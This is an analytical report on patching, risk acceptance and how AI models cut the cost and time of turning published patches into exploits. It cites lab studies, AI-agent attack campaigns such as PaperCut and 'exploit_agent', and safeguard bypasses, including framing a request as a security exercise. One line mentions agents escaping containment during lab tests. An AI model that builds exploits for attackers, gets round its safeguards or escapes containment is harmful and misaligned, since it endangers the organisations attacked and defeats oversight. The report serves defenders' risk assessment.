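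For three weeks Danfoss had been telling customers that their systems should not be directly reachable from the internet, but most owners outside France did nothing, and on November 2 the attackers, or imitators, struck again. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, where about three-quarters of the visible Danfoss panels had been running unpatched versions in October. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* reports that, the same night, intruders reprogrammed cold rooms at three French national blood service sites to reach 110°C before staff stepped in. The Belgian authorities did not know whether the attackers had used AI.

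The contrast between France and its neighbors resembles the finding that organizations running Apache did not patch better after a breach in their state or industry. Even Carrefour, which had 80 franchised stores hit in France, suffered the same attack at 15 stores in Belgium, according to AsiaOne's *European supermarkets rush to patch vulnerabilities after region-wide fridge hack* (2026).

Some owners were attacked while they were still trying to fix the problem. One shopkeeper in the Swedish chain ICA was already replacing the security systems at two stores when the attackers got in. All 23 ICA stores hit that night had equipment connected outside the chain's centrally managed network. The head of a Belgian installation company told the Belga news agency that its affected units needed physical changes as well as a software update. Labor and compatibility seem to have mattered in cases like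 these.

The manufacturer's incentives also played a part. Danfoss had retired some of the old products in 2016 and others in 2021. In October 2025 it announced a strict end to service for them, Martin reports, because continuing support "would place Danfoss under new legal obligations to maintain security updates," a reference to recent European cybersecurity laws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, but not in products sold before December 2027. A law meant to make devices safer gave Danfoss a reason to stop supporting its old ones, at least in the short run. Danfoss' *Tech Insider October 2025* (2025) presents the change as part of the company's commitment to product security.

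### How a risk acceptance works

No investigator has described a signed risk acceptance for the fridges, and most shopkeepers probably never considered whether to accept the risk. Larger organizations have a formal procedure for doing so. Suppose a hospital scanner depends on a computer running an unsupported version of Windows, and its replacement is 14 months away.

The head of radiology, who owns the system, files a request that names the computer, its vulnerabilities, the reason for leaving them unpatched and the date when this will no longer be necessary. The evidence might include a letter in which the manufacturer refuses to support a newer Windows, the price of an early replacement, and an estimate of how likely an attack is and what it would cost. The request also lists compensating controls, such as moving the computer to a separate network with no email or web access. The security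 team should test these controls, for example by trying to reach the computer from a ward.

Someone then has to sign the exception, and it should be a person who is accountable for everything an attack could damage and who can fund the alternative. The security team is a poor choice because it would be taking responsibility for a scanner it can't replace, and so is the head of radiology, who would be approving an exception they want.

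The signed risk acceptance should expire, in this case after 12 months or when the new scanner arrives, whichever comes first. At the review, the signer checks whether the controls still work and whether the hospital has ordered the new scanner. The review should happen sooner if, for example, the vulnerability is added to the KEV catalog.

US federal agencies follow a similar procedure, set out in NIST's Risk Management Framework. The agency assembles a security plan, an assessor's findings and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses with a date for fixing each. A senior manager, the authorizing official, then decides whether the system may run. The official can delegate the preparatory work but not the decision or the signature.

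### What audits find

Auditors find that organizations often start this procedure and then fail to finish it. The best-documented example is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, reported in November 2014 that OPM had missed the deadline for 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorization that year and was running those 11 without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting them down.

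OPM kept systems running after their security authorizations expired. In April 2015 its chief information officer issued a single memo extending all the expired authorizations and those that would expire through September 2016. The inspector general warned that up to 23 systems could end up running without a thorough security assessment. An expiry date is supposed to force a decision, but it has little effect unless somebody is prepared to switch off a system that people need, because extending the authorization takes only one signature.

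In 2015 the agency also disclosed that intruders had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The intruders had used a contractor's stolen login, so the expired authorizations did not obviously cause the breach. A proper assessment might have found the weak login controls.

Audits elsewhere have found that organizations record problems without fixing them. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that tickets for security problems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory sometimes stayed unresolved for more than 180 days. GAO's 2018 review of American weapon systems described a test in which the military had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The testers used the same flaws again to take control of the system. Program officials said that they had identified a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

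These audits show that a flaw can remain for years after an organization has found it, recorded it and set a date to fix it. More scanning would not have helped with the 19 flaws that the military already knew about. The audits don't show how common such failures are, because auditors tend to go where they expect trouble.

### Does the signer bear the loss?

In the hospital example, the decision can depend on who signs the risk acceptance. Suppose replacing the scanner early costs $200,000, and leaving it in place for a year carries a 3 percent chance of an attack that costs the hospital $10 million. The hospital's expected loss is $300,000, so it should replace the scanner. But if only $1 million of the damage would fall on the radiology department, the department's expected loss is $30,000, and a head of radiology who considers only the department's budget will sign the acceptance.

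Timing has a similar effect. Replacing the scanner requires $200,000 at once, but if the chance of an incident is 3 percent a year, a manager who stays in the job for three years has about a 91 percent chance of leaving before one happens.

Investigations show that senior people sometimes lose their jobs over a breach, though the consequences for them are not in proportion to the damage. Equifax's chief executive, chief information officer and chief security officer all left within weeks of the announcement, and OPM's director resigned. Equifax also fired an executive for not forwarding the email about Struts. In 2019, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. Most of the 145.5 million people whose data the attackers took had never chosen to deal with Equifax, because lenders send it their customers' records. These people could not take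 their business elsewhere, so Equifax had less reason to protect them than a shop has to protect its customers.

The supermarkets don't fit this explanation well. Many European stores belong to independent owners, who lose their own stock when a freezer fails. These owners had much more reason to protect their systems than a hospital manager does, yet many left their controllers exposed. Insurance may have reduced the loss for some, but more likely, most owners either didn't know the device was on the open internet or couldn't imagine why anybody would attack a freezer. Making the decision-maker bear the loss helps only if that person also knows about the risk.

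Researchers have published little on how many signed risk acceptances organizations issue, how often reviewers refuse to renew them, or whether people sign fewer when they bear more of the loss. The field studies followed patches and the people who install them, and many of the administrators they surveyed rarely made a formal risk assessment. The case that incentives drive decisions to accept risk therefore rests mostly on economic reasoning and a handful of disasters.

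### The organizations that got away with it

Breach reports leave out organizations that accepted the same risk and were lucky. Suppose that 1,000 firms each accept a risk with a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year. About ten will be breached, and investigators will find an ignored warning at each of them. The other 990 or so will have ignored the same warning without being breached that year, and no report will cover them. Someone who read only the ten reports would therefore overestimate how often ignoring a warning leads to a breach.

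The NHS inspections before WannaCry could not have predicted which of the inspected trusts would be infected, because all 88 failed. The ransomware infected only 37 trusts in the whole of England, so at least 51 trusts that had failed an inspection escaped infection. Some may have patched in time. Others may have been protected by the kill switch that a researcher activated on the first evening, which the National Audit Office describes.

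Owners of unpatched Danfoss controllers could likewise have told themselves, correctly, in September 2026 that they had ignored an update for more than a year and lost nothing. Some may have been right to wait if the chance of an attack was tiny until Claroty published its method, but these cases don't show whether it was.

A better study would start with accepted risks instead of breaches. US agencies already keep signed authorizations and dated lists of known weaknesses. A researcher could compare ten years of these records with later incidents to calculate what share of accepted risks ended in a compromise. Agencies have an understandable reason not to publish the lists, since attackers could use them to find weaknesses that are still unpatched.

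## Experiments on what AI does to the cost of an exploit

The cost of building an exploit used to protect software with few users. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI lowers that cost. They give a model a flawed program, usually along with the patch, and record how many working exploits it builds, how long it takes and how much the computing costs.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) reports a test of GPT-4 on 15 published vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of them when it had the CVE descriptions and 7 percent when it didn't. The other models they tried exploited none.

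Newer tests use harder targets and score proofs of concept separately from exploits. A proof of concept triggers the flaw on demand, usually by crashing the program. An exploit goes further and gives the attacker something, such as a protected file or control of the machine. Models are much better at producing proofs of concept than exploits.

### Firefox and Windows patches

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own models on published patches. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

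The first half of the study used 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages. Each model got the changed lines of source code, the severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and could not see the original bug report. An exploit counted if it read a secret file that the program should never reach, but failed against the patched version.

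Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and turned eight of them into working exploits. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced two working exploits. Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and kept the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to work on every flaw at once to finish in 12 hours. They also ran this part of Firefox by itself, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections.

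Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from compiled files. The 21 flaws, from January and February 2026, were all in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the system within six hours, for about $2,200. It built full exploits for eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed a full exploit.

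Xiao and colleagues compared this with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for rolling out updates across an organization. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled computers and does not force a restart until day 11. On that schedule, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the computers received the patch. Even the 48-hour emergency track at the Australian health agency was four times as long as Mythos Preview needed for the eight Firefox exploits.

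Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. These are limited evidence against the ratings, because they only show crashes and the ratings predict exploitation. Mythos Preview also built a full exploit for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", which is stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers. An administrator who delays patches for low-rated flaws is therefore relying on an estimate of how much effort a person would need to exploit them.

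### Why the success rates differ

Mythos Preview exploited about 40 percent of the flaws in Anthropic's study. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower rates on a benchmark of 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. The agents received compiled versions of each program from before and after the patch, but no source code or description of the flaw.

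| Agent and model | Flaws reproduced | Exploits built | Average cost per task | Average hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | 2.1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | 1.3 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 | 5.8 |

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) searched 10,301 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which Android uses, for flaws that an ordinary app could use to take over an Android phone. Screening left 152 candidates, of which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 38 and exploited 17. The agent exploited 45 percent of the flaws it reproduced, 11 percent of the candidates, and 0.2 percent of the original 10,301.

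Much of the gap between studies comes from the choice of flaws. Every Windows flaw in Anthropic's study was a type that gives an ordinary user more privileges. The flaws in CyberBinGym came mostly from automated testing that looks for crashes, and some may be impossible to exploit. Between them, the agents exploited 22 of these flaws, and Codex exploited 20 of those 22. Anthropic's models also had more information on Windows, including Microsoft's advisory and the code's function names, which Wijayadi and colleagues had removed.

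Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with standard hardening, meaning protections that make a flaw harder to exploit. Codex then exploited two, though they caution that chance and technical failures also contributed to the drop. But hardening cannot explain why CyberBinGym's rates were lower than Anthropic's, since Mythos Preview had to get past the Windows kernel's own protections and still did better.

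The choice of model makes a larger difference. Anthropic ran two of its models on the same set of Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, announced two months later, produced 181. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, a broad set of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit for each. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them and Mythos Preview 157. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on only 17 percent, even with some defenses switched off.

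Spending more also helps, so low success rates in these studies partly reflect the researchers' spending limits. Anthropic spent $15,700 on at most 21 Windows flaws, or at least about $750 each, compared with $28 for each of Codex's tasks in CyberBinGym. In a smaller test on 20 of those tasks, Codex exploited about 12 percent in one attempt and 25 percent in three. Shehada and Qian stopped each experiment at $1,250, and 16 of their 21 failures happened because they reached that limit.

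Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the patch helps an attacker. On 20 tasks, Codex built two exploits when it had only the vulnerable program and five when it also had the patched one. Its average cost per task fell from $36.59 to $31.42. Including the cost of failed attempts, each successful exploit cost about $366 without the patched program and $126 with it, though these are rough estimates because there were so few exploits.

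Written descriptions of the flaws did not help Codex, whose exploit rate on 50 tasks was 24 percent without them and 20 percent with them. GPT-4 had depended on descriptions in 2024, but a newer agent that had the patch did not need them. This further weakens the case Murciano-Goroff and colleagues made for publishing less about flaws.

### Fixes that users cannot install yet

Part of the patch gap is outside users' control. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its public source code before it ships them to users. For the 18 fixes in Anthropic's study, the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview would have produced its first exploit about 18 days before users could install the corrected browser. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly releases.

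Weekly releases may still be too slow. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They gave it only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The test used the whole browser, and visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

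To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the published one. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on October 27, so later attempts should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

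Android users wait much longer for fixes. A Linux fix passes through several versions of the kernel before it reaches a phone, and in the eight cases where Shehada and Qian could measure the whole delay on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, the median was 181 days. The median working time for a successful exploit was 14.3 hours. Of the official system images they checked for these phones, 64 percent contained at least one of the 17 exploitable flaws whose CVE was already public when Google released the image. Someone who installed every update on the first day would still have been exposed. Google's security bulletins mentioned only three of the 17 flaws, so a company managing employees' phones could not have learned about most of them from the bulletins.

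In these cases the manufacturer decides how long the known flaw stays unpatched. A company that uses the phones can still take other precautions, such as restricting which apps employees may install.

### What one exploit costs

Success rates matter less to an attacker than the total cost per exploit, including failed attempts. Codex failed on 80 of the 100 CyberBinGym tasks, but the whole run cost about $2,800, or $141 per exploit. Shehada and Qian's median successful exploit cost $321. With screening and all failed attempts included, the average was $1,692.

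OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the largest run so far, in which the company's cyber model found and confirmed, for $1.2 million, 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take control. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents built working exploits for all of them, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. That price includes searching for the flaws, which an attacker who starts from a published patch can skip. Only about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

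| Target | Model | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs without all the standard protections | GPT-5.6 | 20 of 100 flaws | $141 |
| Firefox, whole browser | GLM-5.3 | 6 of 6 releases | About $1,000 |
| Linux kernel, including the search for flaws | OpenAI's cyber model | 948 flaws | About $1,280 |
| Android phones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 of 152 candidate flaws | $1,692 |
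| Windows kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 flaws | About $2,000 |

Four teams using different models on well-protected targets all arrived at a cost of between $1,000 and $2,000 per exploit. These figures leave out the researchers' own work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox project, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the environment. An attacker who had to repeat all of that would have paid about $17,000 for each of the first six exploits, though much less for later ones.

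None of these studies paid people to exploit the same flaws, so they do not measure how much money AI saves. Xiao and colleagues say that turning a patch into an exploit used to take weeks of expert work. If we guess that it took three weeks and that the expert earned $4,000 a week, the exploit would have cost $12,000, about seven times $1,700.

Shehada and Qian also measured the cost of reusing an exploit. They asked the agent to adapt each of the 17 exploits to a newer build of the same kernel version and to a neighboring version, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for the newer build and $33 for the neighboring version. On physical phones, 12 of 14 trials worked. An attacker who has one exploit can therefore keep it working across a product's updates at little cost, as long as the flaw is still there. Running an unusual version of a common program gives an organization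 little protection.

### Who has the capability

Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models with the safeguards switched off, and Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main tests under special access programs that also disabled them, so an ordinary customer would get less help. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploitation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its newer GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and at first limited it to selected security customers. These limits don't cover every capable model, though, since Shehada and Qian built their exploits using only publicly available models.

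Restrictions of this kind work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately. The developer can then no longer monitor the model or take it back, and users can often remove the refusals it learned in training. The further open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the longer defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes available in this form.

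The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models lag the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's center for testing AI models, also finds GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

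AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would catch up as quickly with the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to get past, since Ament and colleagues presented their request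 as a security exercise and met no refusals.

A risk acceptance often lasts a year. If freely downloadable models stay seven months or less behind the best closed models, then before the review one of them will be able to do whatever the best closed model could do on the day a manager signed the acceptance. Attackers who steal access to a closed model or bypass its safeguards don't have to wait that long.

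### From an exploit to a campaign

Besides building an exploit, an attacker has to find systems with the flaw, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and turn the access into money. Xiao and colleagues say that building the exploit was historically the step most limited by scarce expertise, and that a real campaign still needs the other steps. Their Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and their Android exploits work only if the victim installs the app.

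Tests of longer attacks are rarer and less realistic. AISI's main test simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, in runs that cost about $46. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test provides little evidence about avoiding detection.

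*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe) argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which already has services that move the money and brokers who sell access. On this view, cheaper exploits alone would change little, and agents that help with many tasks at once, privately and cheaply, would have a larger effect.

The arithmetic partly supports Saxe. An attacker pays for the exploit once but pays the campaign's other costs for each target. Suppose those other costs are $200 per target, and AI cuts the exploit's price from the guessed $12,000 to $1,700.

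| Targets with the flaw | Cost per target before | Cost per target after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $212 | $202 | 5% |
| 10 | $1,400 | $370 | 74% |

For widely used software, the main difference is that the exploit is ready in hours instead of weeks. Agents that also reduced the $200 cost would make both common and rare software cheaper to attack.

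## Records of attacks and whether exploitation has sped up

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do for a researcher. Records of attacks are needed to tell whether real attackers have become faster or reach more victims. Most of these records come from companies that investigate break-ins or run decoy servers. These companies miss attacks that nobody notices, and nearly all of them sell protection against attacks.

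### From 63 days to minus seven

Time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first observed attack using it. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, publishes the best-known average. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so an attack before the patch has a negative time.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
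| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reported the fall from 63 days to 32 and then to 5. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported the two negative figures.

The analysis of 2023 started with 138 vulnerabilities that vendors disclosed that year and that Mandiant knew attackers had used (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, Google's security forum). Attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed (zero-days) and 41 only afterwards (n-days). Mandiant had to estimate some of the dates of first attack, because victims and vendors often don't publish them or give only the month or quarter (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*).

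A growing share of zero-days lowers the average time from patch to exploitation even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 40 days after it. If half of the exploited flaws are zero-days, the average is 5 days after the patch. If 70 percent are, it is 9 days before. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the fall to five days in 2023 both to the growing share of zero-days and to attackers using n-days sooner.

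An administrator who reads "five days" as the time available for patching is therefore misreading the number. If the 2023 average covers all 138 flaws, and attackers exploited the zero-days an average of ten days before the patch, then they exploited the 41 n-days an average of about 40 days after it. The ten days are a guess, but any plausible guess puts the n-day average well above five days.

The series is even less informative about old flaws. It covers only the small minority of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and the 2023 sample contains only flaws from that year, so it omits a 2019 flaw first exploited in 2023. The newest averages are also biased downwards, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first exploited in 2027 can't appear in a 2026 report.

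Mandiant's average also measures only the time to the first attack on each flaw. For example, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server in 2025 before there was a patch, and three more began afterwards, according to Help Net Security, but only the earliest attack counts toward the average. An organization that has left a flaw open for a year needs to know its chance of being compromised in the next month, and the time to the first attack anywhere is a poor guide to that.

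### How much of the fall AI can explain

Exploits written by AI can't have caused most of the decline in the average. It fell by 70 days in all, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. In the test of April 2024, GPT-4 was the only model that could exploit any of the 15 published flaws. In May 2026, after the last point in the series, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, first identified a zero-day exploit that it believed somebody had developed with AI.

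Mandiant doesn't credit AI with the acceleration either. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's summary of more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Kutscher (2026) describes malware that queried language models while it ran, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The same investigations show an even steeper acceleration that has an ordinary explanation. Some groups break in and hand the access to another group, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

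The number of exploited zero-days barely changed while the average time to exploit fell from plus 5 days to minus 7. Mandiant counted 97 for 2023, and Google tracked 90 in 2025, as cited by Pesoli and colleagues. Attacks before disclosure were not new. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that Amazon's decoy servers caught attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw in 2025 before its disclosure.

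*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that exploited zero-days averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, then reached 22 in August. This is the best evidence so far that exploitation sped up as models became able to write exploits. But the August figure covers only one month, and disclosures from all sources also roughly doubled between January and July. Defenders with AI tools may also be catching attacks they would have missed a year earlier.

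The security company Rapid7 reports a faster rise, from seven exploited vulnerabilities with high or critical scores in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Seven is too low to be a full count, since Mandiant alone tracked 138 exploited flaws of any severity for 2023. Much of the twentyfold increase probably comes from Rapid7 seeing more of the exploitation that occurs. Its figures on speed are more credible. The median time until a vulnerability entered the KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5.

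### One operator and 440 print servers

Averages of first attacks also don't show how many organizations an attacker reaches. The best-documented case involves PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to track and charge for printing, often on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to record attacks, had been following one attacker's internet address since early July 2026, when the attacker was targeting network equipment from other manufacturers.

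PaperCut published an advisory about two vulnerabilities on August 27. On the afternoon of August 31, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, opened an empty workspace and began building exploits with AI agents. Just under four hours later the attacker controlled a victim's server in Australia, and a little over two hours after that, the victim's whole network. The main campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

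The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, so OpenAI's safeguards on its own models did not apply. Blackpoint Cyber, a second security company, recovered the attacker's project files. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, found that the attacker had used AI to help manage the campaign as well as to help write code.

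Educational institutions owned 204 of the 440 servers. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut rather than a preference of the attacker, which would mean that small organizations can be attacked without being singled out. The attacker did give the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise's count includes 20 servers in those countries, nine of them in South Africa.

Mass exploitation of a single flaw is much older than AI agents, and WannaCry hit far more machines in 2017 than this attack did. The new element is the speed of preparation. One person went from nothing to a working attack in an afternoon, whereas Xiao and colleagues describe weeks of expert work as normal in the past, so organizations have less time to patch. An organization with a 48-hour emergency track, like the one at the Australian health agency, could have installed the patch two days before this attacker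 started, but one that put the patch into a monthly round could not have.

The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations in the campaign. GreyNoise attributes multi-day gaps between entry and full control to the attacker's inaction, and could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, deploy ransomware or sell the access. The agents made entry cheap, but the later steps still seem to have waited for a person. This fits Saxe's argument that making one step cheap does not transform the criminal economy. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack altogether.

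If nobody had attacked the PaperCut flaws before August 31, a measure like Mandiant's, counted from the advisory, would put the time to first attack at four days. The result would be the same if the attacker had stopped after one server, because a measure of first attacks can't show an increase in the number of victims that follow.

### The PHP flaws that attackers tried early

A large share of websites run on the programming language PHP. An OpenAI-funded audit in August 2026 used an AI model to show that two flaws that had been in PHP for years were exploitable in practice. The maintainers prepared a coordinated release, but the details leaked, and they published the fixes on October 21. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that Amazon's decoys had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17.

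CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, wrote that it was unclear how the attacker got the information. A decoy's records would look the same whether the information came from a leak, an independent discovery with a similar model, or a guess based on public code changes. It is also unknown whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. The case shows that attackers can act before there is a patch, but not whether AI helped them. AI did help defenders find the flaws, which, as far as anyone knew, had by then been harmless for years.

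Defenders could learn little about damage from the enormous number of attempts after the release. Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by late that evening. Yet Defiant, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had seen no confirmed compromises by October 22, although its firewall had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for the flaws appeared within days, and that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated. But on October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in an operation with targets in four countries.

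Amazon concluded that attackers now move too quickly for deadlines of seven or 30 days on critical internet-facing flaws, and that organizations should measure patching in hours. This makes sense for the millions of attempts that followed the announcement, but patching within an hour would not have stopped exploitation on October 17, when only a compensating control already in place could have protected an organization. Amazon therefore advises organizations to search their logs from that date onward for signs of a break-in.

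### An attack without an operator

On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that the group's analysts call "exploit_agent". They found evidence of it on an attacker's staging server. According to Otto, several AI agents in the system watch widely used software for new patches, infer which flaw each patch fixes, write an exploit and run it, without human involvement at any stage. Comments in the code were in Russian, and stolen data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google calls this the first attack that AI ran from end to end and thinks more are highly likely to follow. The system leaves conspicuous traces because its makers favored speed over stealth.

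Four weeks earlier, Moody's had written that nobody had publicly documented a comparable campaign by real attackers. According to Poireault's account, Moody's had just described agents that got out of containment while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them, and meant that no criminal or state was known to have done anything similar on that scale.

Moody's was mistaken if "comparable" means an attack on many organizations that agents mostly carried out. The PaperCut campaign had taken place seven weeks earlier. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, had analyzed logs from a campaign in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model looked for vulnerable systems and tried exploits against them. Amazon had described a low-skilled, Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

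If it means an attack without a human operator, Moody's was right at the time. A person launched the PaperCut campaign and chose the product, and the agents requested that person's permission to continue at least once. Google's case had no operator, but Otto gives no number of victims. Large-scale attacks and fully autonomous attacks have each occurred, but no published case is clearly both. One may appear soon, since Moses reports that between October 3 and November 5 Amazon's decoys received requests from agents in several criminal campaigns, all running on the same free software.

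### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to the KEV catalog in 2025, a year with about 4,000 critical ones. Chauvin attributes this 17-fold gap mostly to attackers' lack of time and expects AI to close it, so that attackers exploit every flaw they can.

This is a stronger claim than the participation condition in the economic models, under which attackers skip a target because it would lose them money. Chauvin's attackers also skip profitable targets, because they spend their limited hours on the most lucrative victims. On this view, a small organization can be in danger as soon as attackers have more labor, even if attacking it was already profitable. The PaperCut campaign is good evidence for this view. One attacker with hundreds of agents broke into some 200 servers in education in two days, which few crews would have bothered to do by hand.

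Still, the factor of 17 is not very reliable. The 240 are not all among the 4,000, because CISA also lists flaws from earlier years and flaws with lower scores. The catalog is also incomplete. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on about 1 percent of 2025's vulnerabilities, or roughly 480, twice as many as CISA added. The 12,000 under attack each month in the EPSS data include old flaws and, judging by the PHP attempts, many attempts that failed. So part of the gap consists of attacks that nobody listed, and AI can't close that part.

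Other explanations would leave the gap mostly intact however cheap exploits become:

- A critical score describes the damage if an attacker reaches the system. Many critical flaws are in software that organizations run only behind a firewall, or that hardly anyone runs.
- Some flaws may not be exploitable in practice, especially with the standard protections on, as the CyberBinGym results suggest.
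- One way into a product is often enough, as the Symantec records showed.
- Attackers may have an easier route. Moses describes a Russian state group that, after years of exploiting vulnerabilities, turned to devices that their owners had set up badly.

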